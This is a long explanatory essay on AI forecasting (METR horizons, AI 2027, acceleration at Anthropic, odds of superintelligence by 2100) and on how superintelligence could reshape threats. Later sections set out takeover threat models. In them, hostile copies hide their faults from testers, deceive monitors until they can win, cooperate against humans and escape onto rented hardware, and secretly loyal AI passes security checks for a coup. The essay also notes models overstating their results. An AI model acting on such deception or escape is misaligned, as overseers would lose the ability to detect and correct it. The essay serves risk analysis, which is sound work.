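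The record is least informative about a system that hides a long-term goal of its own. Investigators have found no confirmed case among these incidents, as expected if such systems do not yet exist. But Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion by Opus 4.6, a model that was not trying to hide. A superintelligence that was trying to hide could also go undetected, so the lack of confirmed cases is much better evidence about today's models than about a system far more capable than its investigators.

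## 2024 to December 2026: forecasts move to the next few years

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. By November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since HLMI includes physical work and TED-AI mainly covers white-collar work. Much of the rest comes from measurements of how long a task AI can finish on its own and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody had in 2023.

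### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, but it may finish the others in minutes.

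Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Horizons grow a little more than threefold per year at the long-run rate and about tenfold at the latest rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

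The figure for any single model is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had estimated some of the human times instead of measuring them. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her January prediction, but the two are only loosely comparable because METR had changed the tasks by then.

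A working year is about 2,000 hours, or just over six doublings beyond 27 hours. At the most recent doubling rate, AI would reach a one-year horizon in autumn 2028, and at the long-run rate in mid-2030. Such an AI would be a remarkable software engineer but not necessarily a superintelligence, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check.

METR also tried tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model at coding or mathematics, where a computer can mark each attempt. It is much harder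 to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### The method of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. They wrote the events up to mid-2025, worked out what would probably follow, and continued period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They extrapolated trends, collected comments from more than 100 people, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which players acted out the decisions of companies and governments. The story has one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they keep racing.

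A detailed story is easy to check afterwards, but it is unlikely to come true in full. If a story has ten uncertain steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, it has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Comparing the story's pace with reality is a fairer test. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for AI 2027 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and in July they raised this to about 75%.

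The story has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Without counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the real dates to be somewhat later, because companies could not keep increasing computing power and staff so quickly.

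The AI Futures Project also had a numerical model that used METR's horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges two "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last.

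The second disagreement greatly affects the forecast. With a constant doubling time of four months, eight doublings take 32 months and fifteen take 60. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, eight take about 23 months and fifteen take about 32. The horizon would then become infinite after 40 months, so the forecast would hardly depend on how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal reviewed the model and its code, and thought that readers had taken the model far too seriously.

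The group's dates moved in both directions over the following year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the delay came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that new models had kept up the faster trend in horizons, and that Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

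### Slower forecasts from a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and superforecasters. One question described a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported in late 2025 that the experts gave this scenario a 23% chance.

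The experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030 and to become the technology of the century by 2040. But several doubted that better models would quickly change the world. One wrote that the economy might contain thousands or even millions of bottlenecks, which people would notice only once everything else had become much faster.

The panel gave a 23% chance by 2030 to a scenario about as demanding as TED-AI, well below the AI Futures Project's 35–65% before 2028. Part of the difference is because the panel made its forecasts about a year earlier, when the AI Futures Project also expected later dates.

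In recent years, people who expected fast progress have made more accurate forecasts. In 2022, AI experts in the institute's tournament expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

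Forecasting models erred in the same direction. In 2023 Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to Cotra's biological anchors, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Even 2043 now seems late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. This record is a reason to give less weight to the panel's 23%, but it covers only a short period, and a group that was right about mathematics contests could still be wrong about how soon AI will outperform every expert.

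### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these forecasts depended on how much AI would speed up its own development, and until late 2026 outsiders had little evidence about that. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the question inside Anthropic. The team examined results from released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

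METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. It measured the improvement with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

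The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other companies' models reduced the central figure to 1.4. Anthropic's released models alone could reasonably be read as showing one jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out this reading.

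METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can't check that evidence. METR saw it, so its conclusion deserves more confidence than the public evidence alone would justify, but METR warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

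Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

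### From a doubling to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project published its new forecast the same day. METR had put the speed-up at two times and AI's share of it at 80%. That implies a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 times from AI alone, depending on how the share is calculated, and Lifland and colleagues used 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
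|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each capability gain speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

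The first four methods do not include further acceleration as AI automates more of the work, which is a reason to expect earlier dates. All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They thought TED-AI could also arrive before 2028, because SAR would speed up the research needed for it.

The methods agree quite well, but most of them use Anthropic's own data or METR's analysis of it, so a mistake there would shift several of the dates together.

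Another problem with the last method is that it relies on a few unlikely simulations. In August, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues kept the few simulations that had reached 1.7 and used them to predict what would happen next. This is reasonable if the model has the right structure and the world followed one of its faster paths. If the structure is wrong, the simulations they kept may be no better than the ones they discarded. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date became later.

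They were not sure why the model had failed. They thought one of the most likely causes was how they had modelled AI that is close to fully automating coding. If METR is right about how much AI already helps, the December 2025 revision moved the model in the wrong direction.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A doubling of total progress requires researchers to become far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides the process into stages:

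1. Capability grows because companies use more computing power for training and because they find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally contribute two thirds. If computing power for training keeps its usual pace, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power for experiments, researchers must then work 2.5² times as fast, or about six times.
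3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speedup of four to nine times at the second stage and perhaps ten times after the third. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he objects to the assumption that experiments got no extra computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

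Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress in algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling the computing power for experiments makes algorithms improve about 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45), which makes total progress 1.24 times as fast. To double the rate of total progress in the example above, researchers would have to work about five times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, or about three times as fast with twice as much. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

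Tadepalli also doubts the employees' polls. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the formula implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers to make this kind of choice, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This figure understates the total effect of AI because it excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave researchers.

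Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. Human researchers invented these models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If the speed-up since October 2025 came mostly from a new method or more experiments, there is less reason to expect it to reinforce itself.

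Tadepalli's argument about experiments relies on Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data. AI very likely contributed to the acceleration, and Tadepalli doesn't suggest otherwise. The dispute is over whether it contributed most of the acceleration or somewhat less than half.

### Other forecasts in November 2026

METR's report led many people to change their dates, though not all of them went as far as the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against plans that work only if the decisive events happen in 2027.

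According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel have also changed their minds. Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, so he wants developers to pause. Patel, a podcaster, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

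These people were reacting to the same report, so their agreement does not count as several separate pieces of evidence. Their forecasts also cover different events, since Christiano's 6–12 months is a period in which a takeover could happen, while Patel expects superintelligence to exist by 2030.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

TED-AI is likely to follow soon after SAR only if skill at AI research carries over to everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about this step, which people who forecast later dates usually dispute. An automated researcher might still lack the data it needs to train a model for law, medicine or diplomacy.

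Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They also think people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. This last argument is about what happens after someone builds a very capable system, so it gives little reason to expect superintelligence later.

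Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested open-ended research more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method. The results suggest that in October these models were well short of SAR, but one task can't establish how useful AI is to a whole company, where people choose the direction and AI does much of the work.

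Records of everyday work also show shorter horizons than METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations with internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Those from the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long.

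A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. If real work followed the same trend with that delay, the delay would not matter much for a forecast to 2100. But Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

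- Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.
- The slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, research would become only ten times as fast.
- Chips, energy and the laws of physics limit how far computing can grow.
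- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady, linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can reply that the first obstacle arose when the number of researchers grew slowly, while a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its hardware allows. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is useful evidence about 2027, but Thorstad's obstacles could still appear later, once researchers have used up the easier improvements.

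His objections are much stronger against a sudden explosion than against superintelligence by 2100, because steady progress for 74 years could produce a superintelligence without an explosion.

### If 2027 passes without superintelligence

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance before 2028, a 40% chance between 2028 and 2100, and a 10% chance of coming later or never. If 2027 ends without it, the first possibility disappears and the other two keep their relative sizes. The chance of superintelligence by 2100 falls from 90% to 40/50, or 80%. A forecaster who began with 5%, 75% and 20% for the same periods would fall from 80% to about 79%.

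A failed forecast for 2027 would therefore reveal a lot about the forecaster's method but little about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2100. Knowing why the forecast failed would be more useful. A chip shortage might delay superintelligence by a few years, while a discovery that AI can't learn good judgement by any known method could delay it for decades. Superintelligence would be delayed until 2100 only if one obstacle lasted that long or new ones kept replacing it.

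### Technical limits

Progress could slow a great deal if AI doesn't soon become good enough at AI research. Companies have been spending more on each generation of models. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the price triples every year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, in about ten and a half years. Spending growth would have to slow long before then. This is one reason many forecasts give some probability to much later dates.

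Hardware and algorithms could keep improving for decades after spending levels off, so slower growth would not have to mean a permanent limit. A limit that lasted until 2100 would probably have to involve something that more computing power and better algorithms could not supply, such as experience that takes years to gather in the physical world. No one has shown that such a limit exists. The human brain is evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that a machine could greatly exceed the best people in nearly every field.

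### Prohibitions and agreed limits

People could also decide not to build a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably. When Gizmodo reported on the statement, more than 100,000 people had signed it, including computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Such a prohibition could end well before 2100 if safety research succeeded.

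Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align SAR, and that using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Their forecast assumes no such slowdown, so if governments followed this advice, a late arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a less restrictive approach, a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

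A limit of this kind needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to choose a set of tasks.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies could then stay within the limit while AI became steadily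 more capable.

The causes of Anthropic's acceleration are disputed. If computing power for experiments explains much of it, governments could slow progress by restricting that computing power, which Tadepalli favours. If automated researchers explain most of it, the restriction would still slow them down, but they might find ways to learn more from each experiment.

A prohibition has to last a long time to affect the chance of superintelligence by 2100. If governments adopt one in 2030 and it has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 70 years is about 49%. At 3% a year, it is about 12%. Enforcement could also become harder. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a superintelligence every year, it would take about a millionth as much after 20 years, and inspectors could no longer rely on watching the largest data centres. A strict ban would slow the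 research behind those improvements, but it would have to slow it everywhere.

### The collapse of civilisation

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy the industries that make advanced chips. Either would prevent superintelligence this century only if it happened before superintelligence was built and people did not recover in time. A collapse in 2035 followed by 40 years of rebuilding would still leave 25 years to build superintelligence before 2100, possibly with the help of old research preserved in libraries.

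The risk of collapse before superintelligence therefore depends on how long superintelligence takes. A constant risk of 0.07% a year adds up to about 5% by 2100, but to less than 1% over the next ten years. Anyone who expects superintelligence by the mid-2030s can almost ignore this risk.

### An illustrative calculation for 2100

One way to combine these obstacles is to multiply three probabilities. Nobody has measured any of them, and the values here serve only to show how the calculation works:

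- 0.90 that people could build a superintelligence by 2100 if nothing stopped them
- 0.85 that no prohibition prevents it until 2100, given that it is possible
- 0.95 that civilisation does not collapse first, given the other two

The product is about 0.73. The second value would follow from about a 15% chance of a lasting worldwide prohibition, based on a 30% chance of a prohibition and a 49% chance that it lasts. The table uses different values.

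| Assumption | Possible | No lasting prohibition | No collapse first | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 73% |
| Serious technical limits | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Hardly any technical doubt | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 80% |
| Even odds of a lasting prohibition | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 43% |
| Lasting prohibition very unlikely | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 81% |
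| High risk of collapse | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 61% |
| Low risk of collapse | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 76% |
| All three low | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 20% |
| All three high | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% |

Technical limits and prohibition affect the result most, because reasonable people disagree about them most. Someone can accept every criticism of the 2027 forecasts and still put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 above 70%. To get below 50% by changing only one starting value, they would have to put the chance that superintelligence is possible by 2100 below about 62%, or the chance of a lasting prohibition at about 42% or higher.

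The three probabilities also depend on one another, because a later date leaves more time for a prohibition or a collapse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is technically feasible by 2040 and a 40% chance that it becomes feasible only late in the century. In the first case, the chance of no prohibition might be 0.90 and the chance of no collapse 0.99. In the second, they might be 0.75 and 0.90. The total chance of superintelligence is then 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 72%. Superintelligence arrives in 89% of the early cases but only 68% of the late ones, so prohibition and collapse matter more if there is a long technical delay.

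## After arrival: how a superintelligence could change who poses a threat

A superintelligence could change who poses a threat by adding new dangerous agents, arming people who already want to do harm, putting power in fewer hands, or stopping attackers before they succeed. Several of these could happen together. A government that used a superintelligence to prevent terrorism, for example, would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

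### New machine agents

One superintelligence could mean a very large number of agents, because its developers could run many copies. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He considered a system with roughly human abilities and based his figures on Cotra's biological anchors:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations.
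2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run it for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. That is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each.

This many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could also earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run each copy on less of it, so Karnofsky thinks their number could soon reach billions.

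How much computation a copy would need is very uncertain. Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's processing power was 10¹⁷ operations per second, and if each copy needed that much, the same computing power would run only about 300,000 copies. But each copy might do the work of many people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 to run millions of copies of a powerful model, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at those speeds could do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though Amodei adds that slow physical processes might hold them back.

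Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the copies being more intelligent than people. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would have good reason to worry about such a population even though it had no bodies on Earth. He assumes that the copies are hostile and work together, because he is asking whether they could win.

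Whether any copies of a superintelligence would be hostile depends on what goes wrong in training and whether it affects one copy or all of them. Suppose a developer runs a million copies. Each copy might have its own one-in-a-million chance of becoming malicious, or there might be a 1% chance that training has given the model a fault that makes every copy malicious.

| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
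|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one malicious copy | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least five | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all million are malicious | Practically zero | 1% |
| Expected number of malicious copies | 1 | 10,000 |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000. The expected number for the shared fault is only an average, since the developer ends up with either no malicious copies or a million.

Independent faults would be far more dangerous than a shared fault if one copy could cause a catastrophe alone, but the reverse would be true if it took five or more copies. With independent faults, the developer would also have almost a million loyal copies to watch the few bad ones, whereas a shared fault would leave none.

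The shared fault is closer to how AI systems work, because copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every copy of Betley and colleagues' model, which turned hostile when it read a particular phrase, would react the same way. But copies can still behave differently, because they receive different instructions and see different things. The hostile models in those experiments also often gave a normal answer when someone asked again. The reality is probably between the table's two columns, with groups of copies failing together when they meet similar circumstances.

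A fault in every copy is easier to find than a fault in just one. A developer who tested 1,000 of a million copies would notice a fault that always appeared, but would have only a 0.1% chance of testing the one faulty copy. If the fault also led copies to hide it from testers, every copy would pass.

Sceptics have two main replies to Karnofsky. People could switch off the servers, and other AI systems could fight back.

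He expects hostile copies to behave mostly well until they have a good chance of winning, like rebels who avoid doomed uprisings. In the meantime, they might recruit human allies who could own servers and property for them. He also thinks that running only a few copies would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could multiply on hardware it rented or broke into. These replies are plausible for a patient and very capable system. But the system would have to deceive its owners and their monitoring systems for a long time, and one copy could ruin the plan by giving it away.

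The second, more serious reply is that if many companies and governments had powerful AI, no single hostile system could easily overpower the rest. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many stories about military technology, but thinks it fails if AI systems have goals different from ours and would cooperate against us. His argument depends mostly on that condition. Two systems from different developers might have incompatible goals, and each might do better by cooperating with people than with the other. Copies of the same model have a much better reason to cooperate, so his argument is most convincing if most of the world's AI systems are copies of one developer's model.

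### Better-armed attackers

If a superintelligence obeyed people who already want to do harm, it could do their research, plan their operations and replace most of the accomplices who might otherwise lose their nerve or talk to the police.

A misaligned superintelligence would be a poor weapon, because it might pursue its own plan instead of its user's. So this danger is greatest if developers learn how to make a superintelligence follow instructions but don't control who gives them. An attacker could get access in three main ways, which have different consequences.

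**Open access.** If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. Users would still need hardware to run the model. If a copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, a $2,000 graphics card would be enough. If it needed 10¹⁷, a user would need about a thousand such cards, costing $2 million, so wealthy groups would gain the capability first. If the price of computing halved every two years, the hardware would cost $2,000 about 20 years later.

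**Restricted access.** A company that keeps the weights can refuse requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and ban users. Suppose a billion people use its service and a thousand of them want to kill on a large scale. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still miss ten, and ten might be enough to cause mass deaths. GAO's tests in 2026 showed that current safeguards are weaker than that against a determined user. A superintelligence might be much better at judging what a person is planning, but the company would need to let it examine everyone's conversations closely.

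**Stolen weights.** A thief gets the model without its safeguards, and the company may not know about the theft. Spies and criminals are the most obvious threats, but an employee who objects to one company having so much power might also leak the weights. If five companies each had a 2% chance per year of losing their weights, the chance of at least one loss within ten years would be about 64%. Theft would give the model to far fewer people than open publication would, but those people would be unusually capable and more likely to be hostile. Unlike publication, theft also wouldn't give everyone else a model to defend themselves with.

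AI can increase the number of attacks even if it makes no attacker more skilled. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies escape cyberattacks today only because attacking them isn't worth a skilled criminal's time. If an attack costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of bringing in $100,000, the criminal expects to lose $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack has an expected profit of $4,000, so a criminal with the same motives now has a reason to attack the company.

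Murphy and Stone also explain why this would happen first in computer crime. A hacker needs only a laptop and rented computing power, which are hard to regulate, while a biological attack requires a laboratory and a radiological attack requires radioactive material. Those physical obstacles would protect people for longer, as they did against Aum Shinrikyo. A superintelligence that could control laboratory robots would weaken that protection.

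The best reason for optimism is that defenders would have the same technology, and usually more of it, since a government or large company could run far more copies of a superintelligence than a terrorist group could. If defence is as easy as attack, ten hostile users would have little chance against a million copies working to stop them. But in some fields, attack may stay much easier than defence.

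### Fewer and more powerful agents

A superintelligence that only a few people controlled would reduce the number of dangerous agents and make each of them more dangerous. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that malevolent people, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, can affect the long-term future mostly by gaining power. They focused on the personality traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism). They worried that people with these traits seek power more eagerly, and that some of the traits help them get it.

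Suppose one person in 100 has these traits to a severe degree and such people are five times as likely as others to become leaders. About 5% of leaders would then have them. In a world with ten equally powerful leaders, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be about 39%. With a single ruler, the chance would be about 5%, but nobody would be strong enough to resist that ruler.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the traits of powerful people are hard to measure. Leaders rarely agree to honest psychological tests, and historians who know that a dictator killed millions may read malevolence into everything else he did. Ideology and circumstances also matter, and a ruler with none of these traits could still cause immense suffering in pursuit of a cause.

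Even the worst dictators have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
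- The leader of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to them. These systems could pass security tests, enter service in the armed forces and later take part in a coup.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

They think one person could carry out such a coup, even in an established democracy. In the N-and-p model, ten people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe are as dangerous as 10,000 who each have a one-in-a-million chance. If AI concentrated power so that the ten replaced the 10,000, the number of dangerous agents would fall by 99.9%, but the overall danger would stay the same.

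A tyranny of this kind would probably not cause extinction, but it could last much longer than past ones. In the 14th century BC, the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of Egypt's traditional gods, but Egyptians resumed it after his death. A superintelligence that stayed loyal to a dead ruler's wishes might have prevented them from doing so.

Good alignment would not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient system would be ideal for a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought publication, lists takeover by the people who control a superintelligence separately from takeover by the AI itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, checks for secret loyalties, and sharing the most advanced systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for important systems from more than one independent supplier. An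 AI system that refused illegal orders could help stop a coup, as the soldiers in Moscow did.

The main objection is that no group might stay ahead long enough to take over. Rival companies employ similar people, use similar methods and often copy one another's discoveries. A six-month lead would have meant little when research moved at human speed, but if AI made research ten times as fast, the leader could do in those six months what would once have taken five years. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of a coup could be carried out by computer. Factories, weapons and armies take time to build even with excellent plans, and rivals might notice the work.

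A person who attempted a coup might also lose control of it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued in a comment that such a person would have to trust their AI systems completely, since they could not easily have other people check the systems. If the systems were secretly misaligned, the coup would put them in an ideal position to seize power themselves. This risk gives an ambitious leader a selfish reason for caution, but only if the leader doubts the systems' loyalty.

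### A superintelligence as guardian

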